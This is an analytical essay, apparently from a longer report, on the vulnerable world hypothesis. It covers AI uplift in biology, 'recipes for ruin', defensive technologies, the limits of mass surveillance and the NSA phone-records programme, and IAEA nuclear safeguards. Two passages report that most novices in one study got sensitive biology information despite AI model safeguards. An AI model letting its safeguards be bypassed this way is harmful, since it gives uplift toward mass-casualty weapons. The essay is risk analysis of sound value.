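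The results are very different for work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was fairly small, with 57 people, and some of them had experience of testing AI models, unlike ordinary beginners.

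Together, the two studies suggest that AI has made knowledge much easier to get, but that practical skill remains a barrier, since a plan is of limited use to someone who cannot keep cells alive. That barrier may not last. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some biological design work by themselves, and raises the possibility that automated laboratories will eventually do the physical work too.

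Trials with novices also miss the people who are already close to having the means. GovAI points out that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before. If only a few dozen people in the world have both the motive and advanced training, AI's help to them could matter more than its help to thousands of beginners who would fail anyway. AI developers have run their own tests of how much AI helps people plan an attack, often with only eight to ten participants. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found a notable benefit to novices from Claude Opus 4, which contributed to its decision in 2025 to apply stricter safeguards to that model.

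### Recipes for ruin

AI can spread the means of destruction by helping people follow existing methods, but a new method that needs hardly any skill would spread them much faster. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls such methods "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions for making something immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. He thinks much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk stems from different beliefs about whether these recipes exist.

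He takes them seriously mainly because experts have been surprised before by what nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, was certain that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's doubt was reasonable by common sense, since it seems absurd that bringing two inert lumps of metal together quickly could destroy a city. Physicists needed to know about relativity and chain reactions before they could see why it would.

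Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and a kilowatt-hour, which is almost 4 million joules, costs about five cents wholesale. A bomb is expensive because the material and the device are hard to make. No basic limit on energy guarantees that a weapon of this size must be expensive.

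Nielsen argues that someone might be able to start a runaway disaster with a common substance even though this has never happened by chance in the earth's history, because chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a scientist who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be practically unknown there, but someone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen admits that he has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

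These examples make it unreasonable to rule out recipes for ruin, but they don't establish how likely such recipes are. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might develop. He also notes in a footnote that most possible technologies will probably never be discovered, because there are far too many combinations to search. If so, Bostrom's urn could contain a black ball without anyone ever acquiring the devastating capabilities that his precise version of the hypothesis predicts.

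Nielsen offers an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance remain as weak as they are now. He deliberately did not make it the exact opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, and regards the two as ends of a range. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns events that kill at least 15 per cent of humanity, while Nielsen's concerns the end of civilisation, so a technology almost certain to kill a quarter of the population would fit both. There is also a large gap between them. A technology with a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone would not meet Bostrom's standard of "extremely likely", but few people would call a world containing it friendly.

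Nielsen says he assumed a friendly world for most of his life but now has doubts. He complains that many technology enthusiasts make the same assumption without defending it. He argues that the assumption was sensible when it was hard to cause even moderate destruction, but that the past hundred years of science give reason to reconsider it.

Robin Hanson looks at the same history and sees no evidence that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. In his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar a nuclear weapon is only about as lethal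 as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. One reader objected that thieves do not pay development costs, which is fair, though a thief still has to find the weapon, move it and set it off.

The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that individuals are steadily becoming more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which doesn't make that claim and would be true if a single discovery suddenly made individuals far more dangerous. A graph of explosive power up to 1938 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Still, none of the many things people have invented has yet let one person kill millions, which is some reason to think that black balls are rare among the inventions within easy reach.

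In his second objection, Hanson worries that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. People can imagine unlikely disasters that call for more government and unlikely disasters that more government would cause, and there may be no good way to weigh one against the other. This leaves open whether Bostrom's scenarios are possible, but it means that a vivid story about easy nukes shouldn't count for more than an equally vivid story about a world dictatorship merely because somebody has worked it out in greater detail.

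### Building the defences first

If a black ball is possible, one response is to have a defence ready before anyone draws it, which is the aim of Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. This can work even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention matters. A vaccine is much more useful if it arrives ten years before an engineered germ than ten years after.

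Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, promotes a related idea called "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He set it out in a 2023 essay and updated it in 2025. He emphasises building technologies that make people safer without giving a central authority more power over them. Nielsen notes its considerable overlap with Bostrom's principle, though its politics are quite different from those of the High-tech Panopticon.

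Defence against germs is the clearest example. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens in sewage or samples from travellers to detect an outbreak while it is still small. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill germs in indoor air. Good masks and protective suits can keep essential workers safe while others develop a vaccine.

Such measures are more powerful than they look because infections multiply with each round. Suppose that each infected person infects three others. Starting with one case, the tenth round of infection produces 59,049 new cases. If clean air and masks block half of all transmissions, the tenth round produces only about 58. If they block 70 per cent, each infected person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. At that rate, an attack that initially infected 1,000 people would cause about 10,000 infections in total. Early detection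 has a similar effect, because responding two rounds sooner means starting with a ninth as many new cases.

These defences do not require anyone to know who the attacker is, and they also work against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. So, unlike neck-worn cameras, they would be useful even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were false. But filters do little against a germ that spreads through food or insects, and a disease with a long period without symptoms could reach many countries before doctors noticed anything unusual.

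People also have little reason to pay for these defences. For example, the owner of an office building bears the full cost of cleaner air, while much of the benefit goes to people whom the occupants would otherwise have infected at home or on the train. Nielsen argues that both Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved. Markets supply too little safety for the same reason they produce too much pollution. A standard remedy is to tax activities that harm others, and Nielsen suggests that an "AI danger tax" might work somewhat like a carbon tax, though it would be much harder to set for harms that have not happened yet.

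Differential development also requires people to know which technologies are dangerous. Ćirković criticises Bostrom for treating invention as mostly random and proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in computer games that show which inventions lead to which. He compares this to a good mechanic's knowledge of a car, which covers what the parts do and which tend to fail, but not every detail. Experts could build such a map by combining patent analysis, surveys of specialists and computer models, and then use it to steer away from the dangerous branches.

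Such mapping seems practical for technologies that are only a few steps away. Biologists can already say that cheaper machines for making DNA would help both vaccine developers and attackers. Mapping is much less promising for the surprises that worry Nielsen, since a map drawn in 1900 would have had no branch for nuclear chain reactions. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who say that mapping is impossible, and lists experts who wrongly declared other things impossible. But their mistakes are also a reason to doubt the experts who would draw the map.

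A published map could itself be dangerous. Nielsen recounts how the weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that a crude nuclear bomb would be easier to build than people supposed, but withheld the details. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design, but the necessary plutonium was still hard to get. For a technology with no such barrier, knowing that a recipe exists could remove most of the difficulty of finding it.

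### When attack keeps the advantage

Some technologies may permanently favour the attacker. Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons may be one of them, because there may never be an affordable way to stop a nuclear explosion from doing unacceptable damage. The world has coped so far by making the bombs hard to build, and would have had no other defence if they had turned out to be easy to build. Defence against biological threats looks more hopeful because a germ has to spread from person to person, which gives defenders many chances to interrupt it.

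Whether defences can cope depends as much on cost as on physics. Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote an essay defending Enlightenment values against Bostrom's argument, accepts that a virus costing an attacker $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. Vaccinating eight billion people would then cost $8 billion, which governments could easily afford once. If attackers could design a thousand different viruses, vaccinating everyone against all of them would cost $8 trillion. Cleaning the air costs more at the start but works against many airborne germs at once, so defences that work against many threats have a large advantage when threats are easy to vary.

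Tabarrok argues that surveillance is unnecessary even against a terrible germ, because sufficiently good vaccines, masks or improvements to the immune system would be enough. This contradicts Bostrom less than it seems to. By Bostrom's definition, a technology creates a type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely in the world as it stands, including its defences, so there would be no such vulnerability if masks and vaccines could contain the germ. Better defences therefore reduce the chance that an invention will turn out to be a black ball, but they do not refute Bostrom's claim about what would be needed against a black ball. By reducing that chance, they weaken the practical case for preparing a Panopticon.

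### Would faster progress be safer?

Tabarrok goes further and argues that broad, rapid progress itself protects us. He assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote and that the danger comes from discovering the technology first. In the simplest case, an urn contains only a black ball and its antidote. If we draw one at a time, there is an even chance that the black ball comes out first and causes disaster, but drawing both together avoids this. He concludes that more people should be inventing more things at once.

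Drawing several balls at once helps much less in a fuller urn. Suppose there are 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and that drawing the black ball before the antidote is fatal. If people draw one ball at a time, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they draw ten at a time, the antidote has a 9 in 99 chance of being in the same handful as the black ball, so the risk falls only to about 45 per cent. To bring it down to 25 per cent, they would have to draw half the urn at once. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, the chance that single draws produce every antidote before its black ball is one in 1,024. On Tabarrok's assumptions, random progress therefore gives poor protection, and choosing the order could reduce the risk a great deal.

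His argument from speed is better. If a society can hold out for 20 years after a dangerous discovery and the antidote is 30 years behind, doubling the pace of invention brings the antidote in 15 years, in time to help. But someone still has to manufacture the vaccine or install the filters, and that work may not speed up along with research. Defenders also have to protect nearly everyone, while an attacker may need to make something dangerous only once.

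Tabarrok is also sceptical that governments could choose the order well. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, would stop law-abiding companies that wanted to make fuel for power stations, but it might not stop North Korea or Iran. The remaining work would then be more dangerous on average. Governments also tend to serve organised interests, for example by subsidising farming that damages the environment. Tabarrok prefers to let researchers and funders decide what to avoid. Many people would then make separate judgements, so one mistake would do less harm, but this offers no protection if a single careless researcher is enough to release the recipe.

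Finally, Tabarrok claims that a global surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe. It would need advanced AI to watch everyone and powerful weapons to keep control, and would have reason to look for more. It might also suppress inventions that threatened its position, including antidotes. He points to governments that have killed huge numbers of their own people, though he concedes that none quite reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity.

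Bostrom largely leaves the dangers of surveillance and world government out of his paper, and he does not deny any of this. But Tabarrok's objection is more damaging than an appeal to privacy or freedom, because it uses Bostrom's own measure. If a surveillance state made devastation more likely overall, even someone who cared only about preventing devastation would have reason to oppose such a state. Tabarrok's argument applies mainly to a single authority with near-total control, and is much weaker against narrow oversight of particular dangers such as nuclear material. He also accepts that some forms of global governance have large advantages.

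## Would watching everyone catch the few who matter?

A surveillance system built to prevent catastrophic attacks can err by flagging innocent people or by missing plotters. Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate system would flag far more innocent people than plotters. If a single attack could devastate civilisation, the system would also have to catch almost every plotter.

### A thousand false alarms for every plotter

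Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, which matches Bostrom's figure of one in a million. Suppose also that a detector flags 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and miss 80, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people. Only about one in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be a plotter.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common plotters are (the base rate) as well as on the detector's accuracy. If half of the people being watched were plotters, the same detector would be correct for 99.9 per cent of the people it flagged.

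How much harm the false alarms do depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an investigator took a week to clear each person, about 150,000 investigators could deal with all 8 million in a year, which is expensive but not absurd for the whole world. Bostrom thought that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but jailing everyone this detector flagged would imprison ten times that many. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent to match his ratio.

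These figures are for a system that judges each person once, but a system that runs constantly keeps making new judgements. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 per cent per day, and each day's errors were independent, there would be 8 million false alarms a day. Within a year the system would have flagged about 31 per cent of all innocent people at least once. Clearing each of them just once, at a week per person, would be a year's work for about 47 million investigators. A claim that a detector is "99.9 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless the period is specified.

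### How many plotters could it miss?

If all 8,000 plotters could build a weapon that devastates civilisation, missing 80 of them would be fatal. To have a 99 per cent chance that none of 8,000 independent attempts succeeds, the chance m of missing any one attempt must satisfy (1 − m)^8,000 = 0.99, which makes m about 1.3 in a million. The detector above misses one in 100, about 8,000 times that rate.

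Police also have to reach a detected attacker in time. Even with a perfect detector, about eight attacks would succeed if police stopped only 99.9 per cent of attempts.

The requirement is much less strict if the weapon is hard to make. If only one in 10,000 plotters can make it, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.8, and a detector that misses one plotter in 100 leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack. So the same detector could be useless against easy nukes but protect very well against a weapon that takes rare skills to make.

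### Ways to improve the odds

A designer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, suppose the designer adds a second check. If the system flags people only when both checks raise an alarm, false alarms fall sharply but more plotters escape. If one alarm is enough, the system catches more plotters but also raises more false alarms.

| Arrangement | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed |
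|---|---|---|
| One check of everyone | 8 million | 80 |
| Two checks, both must raise an alarm | 8,000 | 159 |
| Two checks, either alarm is enough | 16 million | 0.8 on average |
| Three checks, any alarm is enough | 24 million | 0.008 on average |
| One check for a sign that only one innocent person in 10 million shows | 800 | 80 |
| One check of 1 million listed suspects, who include half of the plotters | 1,000 | 4,040 |

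If three checks failed independently, they would meet the standard of 1.3 in a million, with 24 million false alarms. But their failures probably wouldn't be independent. A plotter who gets past one camera because nothing he does looks unusual will get past the next for the same reason. If even one plotter in 1,000 prepared in a way that no sensor could pick up, eight would get through no matter how many checks were added.

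Warning signs specific to a weapon help more than general ones such as anger at the government, which millions of harmless people share. Anyone who wants to build a plutonium bomb has to obtain plutonium, and very few innocent people ever try to. In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, the weapon would need only glass, metal and a battery, so no purchase would stand out, and a surveillance system could recognise the weapon only when somebody started putting it together.

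Watching fewer people reduces the work but doesn't necessarily improve the ratio of false alarms to plotters. If a weapon required access to certain laboratories with 1 million staff, and plotters were as rare there as elsewhere, there would be one plotter on average and about 1,000 false alarms. The ratio would be the same as before, but a small police unit could handle that many alarms, and the chance of missing a plotter would be about 1 per cent. The ratio improves when the group contains an unusually high share of plotters, as a good list of suspects would. But a list offers no protection against anyone who isn't on it, which is why the last row of the table has few false alarms and many missed plotters.

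### The American phone-records programme

For more than a decade, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls to look for terrorists. It started in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks, on the president's authority. From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Every day, phone companies supplied the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Most Americans learned of this only in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a leak from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

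Analysts were supposed to search the database only by starting from a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then look up the seed's contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the third step would take in a million numbers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) is the most detailed public account of what the phone records programme achieved. The Board, an independent federal agency with five members, had access to classified documents, questioned intelligence officials and asked for more information about particular cases. After Snowden's leak, the intelligence agencies had listed 54 successes from the phone records and a separate programme that collected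 the contents of foreigners' communications. Only 12 involved the phone records, and the Board examined each of them.

In five of the 12 cases, the records helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In the other seven, they added to or confirmed what investigators knew about existing suspects, though the FBI had nearly always found the same information by other means. The NSA sometimes passed on phone numbers quickly in urgent investigations, but the Board found no case in which this helped to stop an attack. It also found no case in which the programme directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot.

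Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by reading emails that Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, had sent to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The agency was already monitoring the courier. FBI agents followed Zazi to New York, where he abandoned the plan after learning they were watching him. The phone records provided a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already suspected.

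The programme arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case. In 2007, the NSA told the FBI about an indirect link between a phone number in Somalia and one in San Diego. The San Diego number belonged to Basaaly Moalin, whom the FBI had investigated several years earlier and then dropped. A jury convicted him and three others in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but prosecutors did not accuse them of planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme, because his number had already come up in other investigations. In 2020, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but said that officials' public statements about the programme's role in the case were inconsistent with the classified record.

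### Was it insurance?

Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has not yet been a burglary or a fire. Two Board members opposed shutting it down without an adequate replacement. One of them, Rachel Brand, similarly wrote that its value might become fully apparent only when the country faced another large plot and analysts had to search the records of several phone companies at once. The other, Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought her colleagues had put too much weight on whether the programme had stopped an attack. In her view, helping investigators set priorities and rule out false leads was useful too.

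The Board's majority answered that the programme had given no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square. This is good evidence that the programme was not highly reliable, but weaker evidence against the insurance argument. A system with a 50 per cent chance of warning of each plot would miss all three 12.5 per cent of the time, while one with a 99 per cent chance would miss all three only once in a million. The phone records might therefore have helped in some future emergency, but they were far less reliable than a type-1 vulnerability would require.

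Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it. All five supported immediate limits, including dropping the third step of contacts and keeping the records for less time. President Obama had already announced in January 2014 that searches would stop at two steps and that a judge would normally have to approve each seed. A federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015. The following month, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection that November. From then on, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to an approved number. In 2018, the NSA began deleting the records it had obtained under this smaller system because it had no right to receive some of them. It stopped using the system in 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

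The episode is only a partial test of mass surveillance. Analysts started with a suspicious number, so they avoided most of the false alarms in the calculation above. The Board tested whether holding everyone's records added much to requesting particular people's records, and it usually didn't. Phone records also contain very little information, whereas a camera might film somebody building a weapon who had never called another suspect.

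### Following leads and looking for patterns

Defenders of the phone-records programme also argued that it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. In early 2000, the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, without knowing that he was in San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers. A database of American calls could have revealed where he was. But the NSA already knew the safe house's number, and the Board pointed out that the government could have asked phone companies for only the calls to and from it.

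The authorities had other chances to find al-Mihdhar. According to Jonas and Harper (2006), *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, the CIA learned in March 2000 that another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles, but told neither the FBI nor the State Department. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it gave the job to one agent who had never had a counterterrorism lead before, and allowed him 30 days to start. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book under his own name. Jonas and Harper acknowledge that hindsight makes the connections look easier than they were, but these failures came from not pursuing information the agencies already had.

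Jonas, then a data scientist at IBM, and Harper, then at the Cato Institute, distinguish two ways of searching data. In subject-based analysis, investigators start with a known person or thing and trace its connections. For example, an informant says that a man visited Afghanistan in the summer of 2001, business records show that he later learned to scuba dive, and a captured computer reveals that al-Qaeda plans to use divers to mine cruise ships. None of these facts would justify an investigation by itself, but together they might. In pattern-based analysis, which they call predictive data mining, software searches records on a large population for statistical signs that someone may be a terrorist.

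Jonas and Harper support finding terrorists by following leads from known suspects, but reject using predictive data mining for this purpose. Retailers use predictive data mining to decide who should receive advertisements, and it can be profitable even though it improves response rates by only a few per cent, because a wasted leaflet costs very little. Wrongly suspecting someone of terrorism wastes police time and may do that person lasting harm, so a method that works for advertising can be far too inaccurate for security.

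Retailers also have millions of past purchases to learn from, whereas terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another. A model trained on only a few dozen attackers may pick up coincidences, such as where they lived, that won't apply to the next attacker. There are no past cases to train on for a type of attack that nobody has carried out.

A committee that included Charles Vest, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Gil Kerlikowske, then Seattle's police chief, reached much the same conclusion. According to Reason (2009), the committee did not object to data mining aimed at specific suspects, but it criticised scanning the general population for frightening patterns. It agreed that policy would be simpler if software could find terrorists' digital tracks automatically, but wrote that "it is not possible to do so".

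Taipale (2007) disputed the Cato study in testimony to the US Senate, arguing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that controls such as tamper-proof audit records could keep them under familiar forms of oversight. Prediction is easier to defend if it only helps investigators decide which of 500 existing leads to follow first. The base rate among 500 people already under suspicion for good reasons is much higher than one in a million, but that doesn't make prediction suitable for finding plotters in a population of billions.

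### What AI changes

Software can now review recordings that would take too many people to watch. Without AI, Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would be impossible to staff. If 8 billion people each produced 16 hours of video a day, there would be 128 billion hours to review. At normal speed and eight hours a shift, this would take 16 billion reviewers, twice the world's population.

Cheap review doesn't remove the false alarms, though. An AI reviewer that made only one mistake in every 10,000 hours of video would raise 12.8 million false alarms a day. A second AI system could look at each alarm more carefully, perhaps with more information about the person. If it cleared 99 per cent of the original 8 million innocent people flagged, only 80,000 would be left for human investigators. But if it cleared 1 per cent of the plotters, another 79 would escape.

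AI may reduce the problem of having few past attacks to learn from. Older statistical systems needed many examples, but a modern model can follow a written description of what to look for. Experts on a particular weapon could list the steps needed to build it, and the model could check for those steps even if nobody had ever taken them. This seems to be an improvement for known dangers. But if someone had only just discovered a black ball, the operators would first have to learn how to make it themselves, and then put the instructions into a system that thousands of people might be able to inspect, which would bring back Szilard's problem of keeping the secret.

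Rarity also makes the system very hard to test. Its designers could measure false alarms easily, since there are billions of innocent people to try it on. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed no more than 1.3 plotters in a million, they would need to run about 2.4 million realistic trial plots without a miss. For a miss rate of one in 100, about 300 trials would be enough. Actors or software could produce many imaginary plots, but these would reflect what the designers expected plotters to do, and a real plotter might do something else.

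People also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. A warning sign that worked on past plotters may stop working once plotters learn about it, and if every country used the same AI model, they would all have the same blind spots. Plotters would adapt more slowly if the warning signs were secret, but secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the system worked or treated people fairly.

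The safeguards that AI companies use to block dangerous requests offer a small-scale comparison. Screening should be easier for them than for a system of cameras, because they process everything a user types. Yet most participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. The comparison with surveillance is rough, since the safeguards were meant to refuse requests rather than identify plotters, and the finding relies on participants' own impressions. Still, it suggests that automated screening can have large gaps even with full access to what it screens.

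Much of AI's practical value may lie in more ordinary work. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism* notes that the United States has collected petabytes of relevant data over the past 20 years, and recommends automating basic analytical tasks. Automatically translating documents and matching different spellings of a name wouldn't require collecting data about everyone. It would help investigators use the data they already have, which is close to what Jonas and Harper wanted after September 11.

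### Which preparations could mass monitoring catch?

Mass monitoring is most likely to work when preparations are long and unusual. Plots that involve several people are also easier to find, because the participants have to communicate and any of them might tell an outsider or make a mistake.

But many preparations of this kind are visible without watching everyone. Inspectors can track nuclear material, and suppliers can watch for orders of unusual DNA. When plotters write to a known terrorist, as Zazi did, monitoring the terrorist is enough. Filming 8 billion people as well might catch a few more plotters in such cases, but it would bring back the false alarms.

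Someone might finish a weapon before the surveillance system detected it if the work was quick and looked innocent. Street cameras would not help if the work was done entirely on a computer.

Watching everyone could therefore make a decisive difference for only a fairly narrow range of dangers. The weapon would have to be buildable from common materials in an ordinary home, but building it would have to take long enough and look strange enough for software to recognise it before the weapon was ready. Even then, the number of capable attackers would matter. If ten attackers each made one attempt, a system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, but with 1,000 attackers it would almost certainly miss at least one.

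Stored recordings could still help after a first attack. Investigators could trace the attacker's movements, find accomplices and learn what warning signs to look for. This could save many lives if each attack destroyed one city, but it would come too late if a single release of a germ killed billions.

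## How are nuclear and biological dangers contained today?

Governments already contain nuclear and biological weapons to some extent without watching everyone. They keep some knowledge secret, vet staff, guard sites, account for materials, inspect one another's facilities, license exports and seize illegal shipments. Nuclear controls work fairly well because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and easy to measure. Biological controls are much weaker because germs can multiply and even a dangerous amount is easy to hide.

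### What each measure requires

Secrecy mainly delays the spread of dangerous knowledge. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two without the spies.

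Vetting and guarding can be very intrusive, but they affect only people who have chosen the job. In the United States, the FBI checks the background of anyone who wants to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Nuclear weapons sites commonly have a two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon.

Export controls rely on agreement among suppliers. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on a list of sensitive goods but issue their own licences. The Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological goods. National laws can still leave gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of Singapore, where export law covers synthetic DNA from listed pathogens,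 but the law on domestic use lists only natural pathogens.

Interdiction means stopping a shipment in transit. In October 2003, American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and found parts for uranium centrifuges bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, but it had already been negotiating, so the seizure was probably not the only reason. The authorities knew which ship to search because intelligence agencies had penetrated the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

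| Measure | Does it need a central world body? | Whom or what does it watch? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No, but a leak in one country can undo it everywhere | People with access to secrets |
| Vetting | No | Staff and applicants |
| Guarded sites | No | People who enter |
| Accounting for materials | Only if other states need to trust the figures | Materials |
| Inspection | Usually, though two rivals can inspect each other | Declared sites and some suspicious ones |
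| Export control | No, but suppliers have to agree on a list | Buyers of listed goods |
| Interdiction | No | Suspected smugglers and shipments |

None of these measures requires mass surveillance. A central body is most useful for accounting and inspection, because rival governments have little reason to trust each other's assurances about plutonium.

### The plan for a world nuclear authority

The first American proposal for international control of nuclear technology was far more centralised than anything that exists today. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written mostly by five consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, rejected a system in which countries would run their own nuclear plants and inspectors would check them. The same plants could make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have to guess at the owners' intentions. Inspectors who only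 policed other people's work would also soon know less than the people they were checking.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors. Any other enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, it would alert the others without gaining a decisive lead.

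President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no Security Council member should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and then negotiate controls.

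The two plans disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first, and either order required one side to take most of the risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had nuclear weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its weapons before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. Soviet leaders also expected America's allies to dominate the new authority. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

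A more generous offer might not have worked either. In August 1945, before the Americans had proposed anything, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. But the disagreement about who should go first was real, and it would affect any plan to hand a powerful technology to a central body after one country has taken the lead.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that countries run themselves, which is roughly the system the 1946 report rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks on all their nuclear material. The treaty exempts the five nuclear-armed states it recognises from these obligations.

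Each country first declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, and provides the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the buildings with the plans, partly to look for pipes or doors through which someone could remove material unnoticed.

Next comes measurement. The operator records everything that enters or leaves and takes stock about once a year. Inspectors check a selection of the containers by weighing them and measuring their radiation, and send a few samples to a laboratory in Austria. They then calculate:

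Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and finishes with 518 kg has 2 kg unaccounted for. The difference could be due to theft or measurement error. Inspectors compare it with the expected error and with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235).

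Measurement is less useful at very large plants. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An insider could take enough for a bomb without creating a suspicious gap in the accounts.

Seals and cameras help inspectors keep track of nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. Cameras record any movements. Together they provide what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, so material that has already been measured does not have to be measured again. If continuity is lost, inspectors have to find the material and repeat the measurements.

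Finally, inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice, to check the records, seals and recordings. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of ready-to-use plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because turning the material into bomb parts might take no longer than that. The agency reports violations to its 35-country board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council.

International nuclear inspection takes surprisingly few people. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year, visited over 1,400 facilities and reached conclusions about 179 countries. Those field days are equivalent to about 38 inspectors working every day of the year.

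### South Africa and Iraq

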